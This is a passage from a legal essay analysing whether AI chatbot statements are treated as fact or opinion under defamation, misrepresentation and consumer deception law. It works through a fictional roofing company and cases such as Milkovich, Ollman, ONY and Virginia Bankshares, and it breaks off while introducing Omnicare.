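# AI Outputs as Opinion or Factual Representation Under the Law

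## What the law decides when it calls a statement fact or opinion

Courts in the United States and many other countries treat a false statement of fact more harshly than a mistaken opinion. A statement of fact is an assertion that evidence could show to be true or false, while an opinion is a judgment or a belief stated without certainty. Newspapers and credit rating agencies have fought long lawsuits over whether they had published fact or opinion, and AI companies now face the same argument over chatbots. A chatbot can present the same false idea as fact or as opinion, and which it does depends a good deal on how the company trained it.

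Suppose a property manager asks the chatbot on a contractor-finding website about Calder & Pike, a fictional roofing company. The chatbot answers, "Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes." This is false. With slightly different training, the chatbot might have written "In my assessment, Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes", or "It is 70% likely that Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes." The property manager may well cancel the contract in all three cases, but the company's legal position differs in each.

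The flat version is a statement of fact, since billing records would show whether it is true. If a court treats the "in my assessment" version as pure opinion, Calder & Pike has no defamation claim, however careless the AI company was and however many contracts the roofer lost. But the court might not, because a reader could take the phrase to mean that something in the billing records supports the assessment. That would make the sentence an implied-fact opinion, one that suggests the speaker knows undisclosed facts that justify it. Courts have tests for identifying such opinions.

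Proof that Calder & Pike is honest doesn't refute the 70% version, because that estimate leaves a 30% chance that the firm is honest. But the number itself can be false if the evidence supported only 2%, or if there was no evidence. When the number is right, the 70% version is the only one of the three sentences that lets the property manager judge how far to trust it. Calibrated honesty means stating what one's evidence supports, with the confidence it supports. Whether the law rewards an accurate "70%", and whether it punishes a "70%" added to avoid being sued, depends on the kind of claim.

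### Defamation, misrepresentation and deception

Defamation law protects the person spoken about. Most American states work from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law published by a private body of lawyers and scholars. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from a digital rights group, lists the Restatement's elements. Calder & Pike would have to prove that the sentence was about the company, false and damaging to its reputation; that it reached someone else and no legal privilege covered it, such as the one that protects testimony in court; and that the publisher was at fault. It would also have to show a financial loss, unless the law treats that type of accusation as harmful in itself. The label matters because, according to vLex's *§ 6.4.4 Introduction*, an Arizona practice guide, the statement must be provably false and cannot be an opinion.

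How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. The lower standard is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The higher one is actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and doesn't require spite. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct to prove actual malice, and it later extended the requirement to public figures. The Court reasoned that if critics had to guarantee every factual claim, they would hold back even true ones, for fear that they couldn't prove them in court or couldn't afford to try. The same worry applies fairly directly to AI, because a company liable for every false sentence has a reason to train its model to refuse questions that it would have answered correctly.

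Private plaintiffs have less to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) concerned a magazine that had called a Chicago lawyer a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had made no effort to check. The Court let each state choose the standard for private plaintiffs, so long as it requires some fault. Without proof of actual malice, however, these plaintiffs can recover only compensation for actual injury, not presumed or punitive damages. The Court also repeated that failure to investigate does not by itself amount to recklessness, which requires a high degree of awareness that the statement is probably false. If Calder & Pike has stayed out of public controversies, it would probably count as a private plaintiff and need to prove only negligence in most states.

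In June 2026 the Court turned down the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's request to overrule *Sullivan*, so the actual malice rule stands for now. Justice Thomas (2026), dissenting with Justice Gorsuch in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, argued that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history.

Misrepresentation law instead protects the person who believed the statement and lost money. The claim is fraud if the speaker lied, and negligent misrepresentation if the speaker carelessly gave false information to someone who justifiably relied on it. Under the Restatement version of negligent misrepresentation that Tennessee courts apply, the speaker must have supplied the information in the course of business, or in another transaction in which it had a financial interest, to guide others in their business dealings. If the property manager drops Calder & Pike and pays another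 roofer $15,000 more, and the website earns a commission on the new contract, most of the elements are met. The remaining questions are whether the website took reasonable care and whether the property manager was justified in acting on one chatbot answer.

Judges have been wary of negligent misrepresentation claims. vLex's *§ 6.1.3 Negligent Misrepresentation* explains that the case for making people pay for careless words is weaker than the case for deterring deliberate fraud, so the claim has limits that fraud does not. In Canada, the plaintiff must also first establish a "special relationship" with the speaker that gives rise to a duty of care, according to UBC Wiki's *Torts/Negligence Misrepresentation*. Whether a statement is labeled an opinion bears on both whether the speaker gave false information and whether the plaintiff was justified in relying on it. Someone who stakes $15,000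 on what was plainly a guess will struggle to show that their reliance was justified. A disclaimer telling users that outputs may be wrong and should be checked also bears on reliance.

Consumer deception law concerns the market as a whole, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue. In the United States the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission. A policy statement from the FTC (1983) defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they choose or do. The Commission does not have to show that anyone was deceived, and the seller's knowledge and intent are not part of the test. If the website's chatbot disparaged roofers who pay no commission, homeowners would be choosing from a distorted market, and that could be enough to count as deception.

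Phrasing protects a company less under the FTC's approach than in defamation law. The FTC generally leaves correctly stated opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits, but not when the speaker doesn't honestly hold them, when they misrepresent the speaker's qualifications or basis, or when people reasonably hear an implied fact. It also usually tolerates puffery, which is sales talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. But it refused to excuse an advertiser who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement made buyers likely to believe it. A pro forma disclaimer won't necessarily cure a misleading message either, which should concern any company that relies mainly on a line of small text under the chat window.

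### Hallucination and calibration

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step checks the answer against the world, so some of the output is hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts an earlier incident in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for filing legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes ten claims at 80% confidence, about eight are true.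 A model that gets only five right is overconfident, and one that consistently gets all ten right is underconfident.

Ten claims are too few to test a model's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, so an auditor would want hundreds. This is awkward for the law, because a defamation suit is usually about one sentence. The two false claims in a well-calibrated batch of ten are as false as any others and do as much harm to the people they concern.

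The "70%" in the Calder & Pike sentence is generated text, and it need not match any probability inside the model. A model could produce all three phrasings from the same internal probabilities. Kalai and colleagues report that these internal probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage, in which models learn from a huge body of text. Later training can spoil this. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, a model it released in 2023, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

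The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to models fresh from pretraining, though the title suggests that calibration and truthfulness conflict. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no learnable pattern. But developers don't have to release a model in that state. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a system would be dull to use, but because it is possible, a developer can't defend every false sentence as a mathematical necessity.

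### Credit ratings

Long before chatbots existed, credit rating agencies were selling graded assessments of how likely a borrower or security was to pay what it owed. A typical scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and the line between "investment grade" and "speculative" falls between BBB and BB. The largest agencies charge the companies and governments whose debt they rate. The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns that this may tempt an agency to rate too generously to keep a client.

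Many people think that is what happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies often gave AAA ratings to securities built from bundled loans, then cut many of them to below investment grade. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes two explanations. Critics say the fees gave the agencies a motive not to examine the securities too closely, while defenders say the agencies made honest mistakes because they expected house prices to hold up, as many respected observers did.

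Credit rating agencies called their ratings opinions partly because the description is fair. A rating is a forecast that combines models with judgment about a borrower's management, and AAA debt does sometimes default, so one default does not prove the rating false. The SEC, which regulates the agencies, used the same word in an archived page, *Credit Rating Agencies*, which defines an agency as a firm that "provides its opinion" on creditworthiness. The agencies also had a legal reason to use the word. An agency that has only given an opinion can claim the law's protection for opinions, and an investor who lost money then cannot rely only on the rating having been wrong.

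A credit rating, however, is harder to check than a claim that something is "70% likely". It generally ranks borrowers against each other without giving a probability, and the SEC notes that corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same grade. Registered agencies must publish their default statistics every year, but there is no agreed way to measure how accurate their ratings are. If a chatbot gave percentages, its critics could check them much more easily.

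### Speaker, fault and immunity

Arguments about whether a chatbot's statement is opinion tend to mix that question with others, starting with whose statement it is. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to users under its own name, though one company can be both. In the roofing example, the website is the deployer, and it may have licensed its model from someone else. In 2026, according to Techdirt, a Munich court held that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content. A claimant can tell from that ruling whom to sue, but not whether a given summary is fact or opinion.

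Fault is also a separate question from whether a statement is fact or opinion. A chatbot can make a clear, false statement of fact without the company being liable, because nobody there was careless. Actual malice is even harder to prove when no human read the sentence before it went out, and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses an unusual theory for proving it in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Judges are only beginning to work out what a company "knows" through its software. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam investment advertisements on Facebook, the judge refused to let Meta plead ignorance merely because it used a program to screen advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge gave too little attention to the harder question of when a machine can be said to know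 anything.

Section 230, a US statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists what a defendant must show to get this immunity: that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as publisher or speaker, and that the content came from another party. The last is hard to show when a chatbot wrote the content. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not protect a company whose AI produced the words. In the March 2026 ruling in *Bouck*, the judge held that Section 230 did not cover the part of the false text that Meta's AI tool had allegedly generated. On the same day he dismissed a companion case in which Meta had allegedly only amplified the scammers' own words.

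The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 immunity but still lost. In June the judge dismissed their suit because a federal securities statute barred it. As Goldman observes, the theory that had defeated immunity, that the false statements were partly Meta's own, also led to the dismissal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that the federal appeals court covering California decided in August that a company denied Section 230 protection cannot appeal that ruling until it has litigated the rest of the case. For an AI company denied immunity, the cheapest way to end the case may be to persuade the trial judge early on that the disputed sentence was only an opinion.

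## How courts tell fact from opinion in defamation

American courts generally treat whether a statement is fact or opinion as a question of law, which a judge can decide without a jury. Today's test grew out of a remark the Supreme Court made in passing in 1974.

Before then, opinions had no general protection. A derogatory opinion could be defamatory even if nobody could prove it true or false. The main safeguard was a defence called fair comment, which covered a speaker's actual opinion on a matter of public concern if the opinion rested on true facts and the speaker wasn't speaking solely to cause harm. It did not cover false statements of fact, even implied ones.

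### From *Gertz* to *Milkovich*

In *Gertz*, a Chicago lawyer's suit over a magazine article that called him a "Leninist", the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea", and that the country relies on competing ideas, not judges and juries, to correct bad opinions. It added that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. The Court did not need these remarks to decide the case, which concerned how much fault a private person must prove. But many lower courts read them as an order to protect all opinions absolutely, and so had to work out which statements were opinions.

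The best-known attempt is the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Bertell Ollman, a Marxist political scientist at New York University, was in line to head a department at the University of Maryland. The newspaper columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote that he wanted to use the classroom to prepare for revolution, and they quoted an unnamed professor who said that Ollman had "no status within the profession". To decide whether the average reader would take such statements as fact, the court asked four questions:

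1. Do the words have a precise meaning that most people share? New York's courts had let a judge sue over "corrupt" but not over "incompetent".
2. Could anyone prove the statement true or false?
3. Would the surrounding text lead people to read it as opinion? Cautious wording makes readers less likely to assume that the writer is holding back damaging facts.
4. What kind of publication is it? People expect looser and harsher claims on an opinion page than on a front page.

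The columnists won on every statement. The remark about Ollman's status was the hardest for the court, and Judge Bork, who agreed with the result, thought it was plainly a factual claim on its own. The majority protected it largely because it appeared in an opinion column. They wrote that the same quotation would be "quite another matter" in an academic publication that rated scholars' standing. An AI company can't easily use this argument, because people use the same chat window for jokes, advice and reference.

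Six years later the Supreme Court returned to the question in a case about a high school wrestling coach. A brawl had broken out at a 1974 match in Ohio, and the state athletic association put the home team on probation. The coach, Michael Milkovich, testified at the association's hearing and again in court, where a judge overturned the penalty. The next day a sports columnist wrote that anyone who was at the match "knows in his heart that Milkovich and Scott lied at the hearing". Scott was the school superintendent.

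During litigation that lasted nearly 15 years, Ohio's highest court ruled in Milkovich's case that the column was factual, and two years later, in Scott's case, that it was opinion. The court reached the second ruling by applying the *Ollman* questions. The wording and verifiability of the charge pointed to fact, but the court gave more weight to the "TD Says" caption, which carried the columnist's initials, and to the column's placement on the sports page, where readers expect hyperbole.

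In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the coach by a vote of seven to two. It declined to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinion, explaining that the *Gertz* passage had used "opinion" to mean something like "idea". The Court thought existing rules already protected speakers enough. Under those rules, the plaintiff must be able to prove the statement false, at least when a media company is speaking on a matter of public concern. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires this for other defendants. A reasonable reader must also be able to take the words as stating actual facts about someone.

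That second requirement protects parody and exaggeration. In an earlier case, a newspaper reported that people at a public meeting had called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The Court held that even a careless reader would see that nobody was accusing him of the crime. The first requirement protects judgments that no evidence could settle, such as the Court's example that Mayor Jones shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. The mayor couldn't sue over that statement, though he could sue over "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar".

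The wrestling column failed both tests for protection as opinion. A court could check the accusation of perjury by comparing what Milkovich had told the association with what he later told the judge, and nothing in the column's tone suggested that the writer didn't mean the accusation.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, dissented but accepted almost all of the majority's law. He noted that the columnist, who had watched the match and the first hearing but not the court hearing, began using "apparently" and "probably" just where his own knowledge ended. Brennan thought the columnist was obviously guessing. The justices broadly agreed on the test but disagreed about what one newspaper column meant, which suggests that it will be hard to predict how a judge will read a chatbot's answer.

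Judges still look at context. D.C. courts have noted that *Milkovich* rejected *Ollman*'s multi-factor test but did not weaken *Ollman*'s discussion of op-ed columns.

### Why "in my opinion" rarely helps, and disclosure does

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts that led him to that conclusion, and that the words "In my opinion" remove neither the implication nor the harm to Jones. It quoted Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote that letting a writer escape liability by adding "I think" would be "destructive of the law of libel." The D.C. Circuit had thought Friendly's point overstated for vaguer remarks, but it agreed that cautious wording does little to soften an accusation of crime. Billing insurers for repairs that never happened is a crime, so adding "In my assessment" to "Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs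 it never makes" probably gives little protection.

Disclosing the facts behind an opinion can protect the speaker from liability. Under section 566 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977, a defamatory opinion can support a lawsuit only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts as its basis. The Restatement gives the example of a man who says of his neighbour, "I think he must be an alcoholic". If the man gives no reasons, a jury could find that he was hinting at something he knew. In a second version, he explains that the neighbour moved in six months ago and that he has seen him only twice, sitting in the backyard around 5:30 with a drink in his hand. The man is not liable in this version, because the listener can see that these facts don't support his conclusion.

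The rule therefore doesn't require good reasoning. A speaker who discloses a true basis can draw an unreasonable conclusion from it, because the audience has a chance to reject the conclusion, which it would lose if the speaker hid the basis.

In *Milkovich* the Court warned that even when a speaker states the facts behind an opinion, the opinion may still imply a false fact if those facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker misjudges them. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Calder & Pike billed for 40 roofs last month and has one crew. I think it bills insurers for repairs it never makes." If both facts are true, this is much like the example of the man in the deck chair. If the company also hires subcontractors, the chatbot has left out the fact that would clear the company. If the chatbot made up the 40 roofs, the opinion loses its protection because its stated basis is false. Language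 models can hallucinate reasons as easily as conclusions, so a developer can't make its product safe just by training it to give reasons.

A recent example is *Musk v. Brody*, which the Texas Court of Appeals decided in March 2026. After two far-right groups fought each other at a Pride event in Oregon in 2023, people on Twitter, relying on little more than a resemblance, wrongly identified one of the brawlers as Ben Brody, a student in California. They also shared a fraternity post that said Brody planned to work for the government, which fit a theory that the brawlers were undercover agents. Brody published a denial, along with card receipts and video footage that placed him in California. The next day Elon Musk tweeted, "Looks like one is a college student (who wants to join the govt)", and called the affair "a probable false flag situation".

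Brody conceded that the tweet was an opinion but argued that it implied undisclosed facts. The court disagreed. Musk hadn't named him, so only people who had seen the earlier posts could tell that the tweet was about Brody, and they already knew what Musk was relying on. The court also thought that Twitter users didn't expect rigorous accuracy there and would take "looks like" as a sign of opinion. Because it found no actionable statement of fact, the court didn't decide whether Musk had been careless.

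The Texas judges counted every federal appeals circuit and nearly every state as accepting section 566, though courts don't all apply it in the same way. The D.C. Circuit had thought the section could mislead, because its comments might suggest that stating the facts is the only way to show that a remark is opinion. Placing the remark on an op-ed page can also show that it is opinion.

The American Law Institute (ALI), which publishes the Restatements, is preparing a replacement. In 2026 its members approved a draft that covers defamation. According to ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* page, the draft has separate sections on materially false statements of fact and on defamation by implication. The wider project will also cover new legal issues that the internet has raised.

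### Honest opinion in England

In English law, section 3 of the *Defamation Act 2013* replaced fair comment with the defence of honest opinion and dropped the requirement that the subject be of public interest. To use it, the defendant has to show that the statement meets three conditions.

First, the statement must be one of opinion, judged by how an ordinary person would understand it. The government's explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* add that an inference of fact is a form of opinion. That may help a speaker who is clearly drawing a conclusion, such as "he must have lied", though the words must still be recognisable as comment.

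Second, the statement must indicate the basis of the opinion, "whether in general or specific terms". Under English law, a restaurant reviewer doesn't have to list every bad dish, but must make clear that the opinion is about a meal at the restaurant.

Third, there must have been some fact, at the time of publication, that could have led an honest person to the opinion. The basis can also be something asserted as fact in an earlier privileged statement, such as a protected report of court proceedings or an article in a peer-reviewed journal. One relevant fact may be enough, but the defence fails if that fact is too weak for an honest person to have based the opinion on it.

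A defendant who meets all three conditions still loses the defence if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A defendant who publishes someone else's opinion loses the defence if the claimant proves that the author didn't believe it and that the defendant realised this or should have done.

American law puts much less weight on sincerity than English law does. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false because the speaker does not think so or because Jones did not lie. Ordinarily only the second kind of falsity supports a defamation claim, though the first may help to prove malice. In England, defendants lose the honest opinion defence if they did not hold the opinion. That rule is awkward to apply to a sentence written by software, because it is unclear whose belief the court should examine.

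A newspaper publisher successfully used the honest opinion defence in *Dyson v MGN* in 2023. Preston (2024), in *When can a libel be defended as honest opinion*, calls the ruling important authority on how to read the defence's third condition, but warns that even lawyers sometimes find it difficult to say whether a defendant has established the defence.

### Contested science

Verifiability is a less reliable guide when experts disagree about what the evidence shows. The Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) concerned two rival treatments for the lungs of premature babies. Chiesi, which made one of them, paid for a database of patients and hired doctors to present findings from it. In 2011 those doctors and a co-author reported in a peer-reviewed journal that ONY's competing product "was associated with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death".

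ONY objected that the authors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which it said would have shown that the babies given Chiesi's drug were healthier to begin with. It sued for false advertising and under related state laws, and the court applied the same free speech principles that govern defamation.

ONY argued that a scientific claim purports to state a fact that evidence can refute. The court agreed that such conclusions are verifiable in principle but still treated them as closer to opinion. It reasoned that research findings are tentative and that the scientists who read them know this. Other researchers can challenge the methods or try to repeat the work, and are better placed to do so than a judge.

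The protection applies only if the authors draw their conclusions from data that aren't fraudulent, describe the data and methods accurately, and address a subject of legitimate ongoing scientific disagreement. It also helped that these authors had disclosed who paid them and admitted that differences in dosage might explain the result.

Calling a claim about death rates an opinion is odd, and the court's reasoning fits uneasily with *Milkovich*, which put great weight on whether evidence could settle the charge. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* welcomed protection for scientific speech but complained that the ruling had further muddled the line between fact and opinion. The decision makes more sense as a case about disclosed evidence. ONY alleged that the researchers had drawn the wrong inference from their numbers, not that they had invented them, and its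 own officers, who were paediatricians, published rebuttals in the same journal.

That defence of the ruling works only for readers who can follow the argument. Tushnet (2013), in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*, wondered whether later courts would confine the ruling to claims made to specialised audiences. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving "Scientific Debates"*, thought the central holding was sound but its broad language could cause problems. If a chatbot told a parent that one drug carried a 49.6% higher risk of death, without mentioning the study's design or funding, the developer would struggle to rely on this case.

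### Probabilities, forecasts, summaries and "scam"

None of these cases settles how a court should treat "It is 70% likely that Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes". Brennan's dissent would help the AI company, because he wrote that when listeners can see that a speaker is only guessing, the plaintiff would have to prove that the speaker hadn't really drawn the inference. But "70%" sounds less like a guess than "maybe". A property manager could well assume that someone had looked at complaints or invoices. If nobody had, Calder & Pike, the roofer, could argue that the number implied incriminating evidence that doesn't exist.

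The Texas Court of Appeals tolerated Musk's use of the word "probable" mainly because his readers already knew his evidence. An AI company would be in a much better legal position if its chatbot gave the evidence along with any probability it stated. Without reasons, even a well-calibrated estimate of 70% could carry more legal risk than a foolish guess that included them.

Forecasts are easier to defend. The D.C. Circuit's clearest examples of fact describe "present or past conditions" that someone could have observed, while "Calder & Pike will be bankrupt by June" describes a future event. If the firm is still solvent in June, the forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show it was false when the chatbot made it. But if the chatbot adds "because it has stopped paying its suppliers," it makes a claim about the present that the suppliers' records could disprove. Even without that reason, the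 forecast might suggest to some readers that the speaker has seen the company's accounts.

Whether a summary of a document counts as fact or opinion depends largely on whether the writer is reporting what the text contains or interpreting it. In *Ollman* the court gave critics a lot of freedom because readers know that a critic interprets and quotes selectively, but it would not extend that freedom to misquoting authors or attributing to them things they did not say. The Second Circuit similarly let Chiesi and its distributor promote the journal article because ONY had not alleged that they misstated the article's conclusions. The court indicated that a claim of distortion would have been harder to dismiss.

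Suppose a chatbot summarises a ruling in which a judge dismissed a fraud claim against Calder & Pike. "The judge seemed irritated with Calder & Pike" is interpretation, but "The judge found that Calder & Pike committed fraud" is a false statement of fact. A link to the ruling may not cure the error, since people ask for summaries so that they don't have to read the document.

"Scam" can be a statement of fact or an opinion. Christie (1977), in *Defamatory Opinions and the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, pointed out that some evaluative words imply that the speaker knows specific facts, while others have little or no connection with any. "Calder & Pike is a scam", on its own, suggests that the firm takes money for work it doesn't do. "They charge $900 to clean a gutter, what a scam" is a complaint about a price, and readers can decide whether it is fair, as they could with the developer's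 "blackmail". But if a homeowner asks a chatbot whether Calder & Pike is a legitimate business and it answers "No, it's a scam", the homeowner will probably take that as a statement of fact, because the question was a factual one.

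## When an opinion is itself a misrepresentation

Calder & Pike, the roofer, would sue over what a chatbot's opinion implied about its business. A property manager who trusted the chatbot and lost money has a different complaint, because an opinion also implies that the speaker meant it and had some reason for it. Misrepresentation law sometimes treats that implication as a false statement in its own right.

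Under Section 538A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, opinions include both uncertain beliefs and judgments about matters such as quality, value or authenticity. "I think Calder & Pike is licensed" expresses an uncertain belief that the licensing board could confirm or refute, while "Calder & Pike does beautiful work" is a judgment of quality.

Listeners usually can't sue over a statement of opinion. *Brief of Common Law Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Young, Sabella and Check, 2014) lists the usual reasons: people shouldn't rely on opinions, bargaining involves some sales talk, and nobody can prove an opinion false. These reasons are weak when the speaker knows far more than the listener, and courts have made exceptions for such cases.

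### What a listener may assume

Section 539 of the Restatement covers opinions about facts that the listener doesn't know. The listener may, if it is reasonable, take such an opinion to imply that the speaker knows nothing incompatible with it, or that the speaker knows enough to justify it. The second implication is much stronger, since a person who has looked at nothing can truthfully say that he knows of no contrary facts. Young and colleagues cite the Restatement's example of an auditor who is known to have examined a company's books and calls its finances sound. If he never made the examination, he has misrepresented a fact.

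An opinion's fair basis is the inquiry or knowledge that a listener may reasonably assume lies behind it. How much the listener may assume depends on who is speaking. Under section 542, people dealing with each other generally can't rely on each other's opinions unless the speaker claims special knowledge, holds a position of trust or has worked to win the listener's confidence.

In 1998 Vern Westby needed money to pay bills, so he took a *Titanic* survivor's "Inspection Card", in effect her ticket, to the biggest antique dealer in Tacoma, Washington. By Westby's account, the dealer told him that he "couldn't fetch $500" for it. Westby sold him the card and some postcards for $1,000. About six months later the dealer auctioned the card for $100,000 plus a $10,000 buyer's premium.

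In *Westby v. Gorsuch* (2002), Judge Seinfeld upheld an $18,700 verdict for Westby. Valuations are opinions under section 538A, but the jury could treat the dealer's valuation as a statement of fact because Westby had no ready way to check it and the dealer wanted him to act on it. There was also evidence that the dealer didn't believe his valuation, since he testified that he would have paid $750 to $800 for the card alone. A rival dealer in Westby's position would have struggled to show that his reliance was justified.

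Section 552, on negligent misrepresentation, covers speakers who are honest but careless. It requires reasonable care both in obtaining information and in communicating it, so a careless summary of good research can lead to liability. In the California Supreme Court's *Gagne v. Bertran*, buyers of building lots had hired a man to test the soil. He got the depth of the loose fill wrong, and the foundations cost about $3,000 more than they should have. The court reasoned that even if his report was an opinion, an expert's unequivocal statement implied that he knew facts to justify it. His clients could expect him to be competent, though not infallible.

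Because carelessness is much easier to prove than fraud, section 552 generally limits who can sue to people the speaker meant to inform or knew the information would reach. In a Massachusetts case reproduced in *Economic Harm*, an investor sued the auditor of a company called Gulf over a report on the company's finances and lost because the auditor had breached no duty to that investor. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is clearly the intended audience for the answer, but a friend who receives a screenshot of it may not be.

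### The English cases

An English court dealt with the same problem in *Smith v Land and House Property* (1884). The sellers of a hotel described the man renting it as "a most desirable tenant", although he was behind with the rent and had recently paid only under pressure. The sellers said this was just their opinion. Lord Justice Bowen answered that when one side knows the facts better than the other, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify that opinion. The sellers, as landlords, knew better than the buyer whether the tenant paid his rent.

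In *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1927), an appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council in London reached the opposite result. A farmer selling land told the buyer that it would carry 2,000 sheep. It turned out not to, but both men knew that nobody had run the land as a sheep farm before. The court held that the buyer could only have taken the figure as an honest estimate, and the farmer had given it honestly.

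In *Esso v Mardon* (1976), the oil company told a prospective tenant that a new petrol station would sell about 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. The planning authority had made Esso build the station back to front, with no access from the main street, but Esso had not redone its estimate. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months. The Court of Appeal held that a forecast from a company with Esso's expertise carried a promise that it had been prepared with reasonable care, and that Esso had broken this promise. The court did not treat the forecast as a guarantee of sales.

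Courts treated "most desirable" as a misrepresentation and "2,000 sheep" as harmless, although the first phrase is much vaguer. Both decisions depended on whether the speaker had better access to the facts. Flinn and Black describe a more recent dispute over a building marketed as "60% NBS", a New Zealand measure of earthquake strength relative to the standard for new buildings. The court held that the figure was expert opinion. It came from an initial assessment, with warnings that a detailed one could change it, and a different result later did not make the first assessment untrue.

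Listeners also have to guess how far off a forecast might be. In a 2002 English appeal published on BAILII, a contractor bid for work using its customer's forecasts of sales and installations. The contractor's witness had expected the figures to vary by 5% or 6%, maybe 10%, and said he would have been "flabbergasted" if they had turned out to be half the forecast. The trial judge did not treat the forecasts as a guarantee. If the customer had given a range, the contractor would have had less to guess.

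### Where puffery ends

Sellers are generally not liable for puffery, or vague sales talk. Courts have treated "museum quality" as puffery, along with a dance studio's assurance that a customer had great potential, according to Meyer, Suozzi, English & Klein's *Appraisers, Experts and Other Professionals Can be Held Liable for Fraud* (2025). Specific claims are usually not protected. An advertiser could call its lamps far brighter than any earlier lamp for home movies, but when it promised "35,000 candle power and 10-hour life", the court found a possible claim for false advertising.

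Vague praise can also stop being puffery if the speaker knows facts that plainly contradict it. An Illinois real estate agent told a couple that the builder of a house was "one of the best in the area". She knew he had never built anything before, and she didn't tell them that she was his wife's aunt. One side of the house was at least 13 inches higher than the other. An appeals court held that a jury could treat her praise as a statement of fact.

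Courts usually justify the puffery rule by saying that sensible buyers ignore puffery. In *On Puffery*, Tushnet (2019) objects that judges have little support for their claims about which statements consumers disregard. She would have judges ask instead which claims are too difficult for a court to evaluate, a question they are qualified to answer. Either version of the rule favours sellers who stay vague. If an AI company advertises "answers you can trust", that is probably puffery, but "right 95% of the time" is a claim that can be tested.

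Puffery is harder to defend where the law requires candour. O'Hare argues in *The Resurrection of the Dodo* that courts are wrong to dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague corporate optimism as puffery, because the assumptions behind the rule don't hold in securities transactions. The directors in the next case tried a similar defence.

### *Virginia Bankshares*: a belief the speaker does not hold

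A company that owned 85% of a Virginia bank wanted to force out the remaining shareholders through a merger, at $42 a share. According to Oyez, the bank's directors asked shareholders to vote for the plan and told them the price would give them a "high" value for their stock. A shareholder, Doris Sandberg, sued. The jury's verdict implied that the directors hadn't believed what they wrote.

In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors argued that words like "high" and "fair," which they had used to describe a price of $42 a share, were too indefinite to be false. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because people in business expect such words to rest on facts. Whether $42 was high depended on the bank's assets and prospects, which accepted valuation methods could measure. The Court held that a knowingly false statement of opinion could be a misstatement of material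 fact under the rules on soliciting shareholder votes. However, a director who thinks he is lying but turns out to be right is not liable, because he is unlikely to have harmed anyone.

Sandberg lost anyway, because the merger did not legally need the minority's votes. The Court did not have to decide how the law treats an opinion that a speaker sincerely holds for no good reason, because the directors had disbelieved their own statement.

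### *Omnicare*: three ways an opinion can mislead

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) filled much of that gap. Omnicare was the largest US provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents. To offer stock to the public, it filed a registration statement, a disclosure document required by US law, in which it wrote that "we believe" its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

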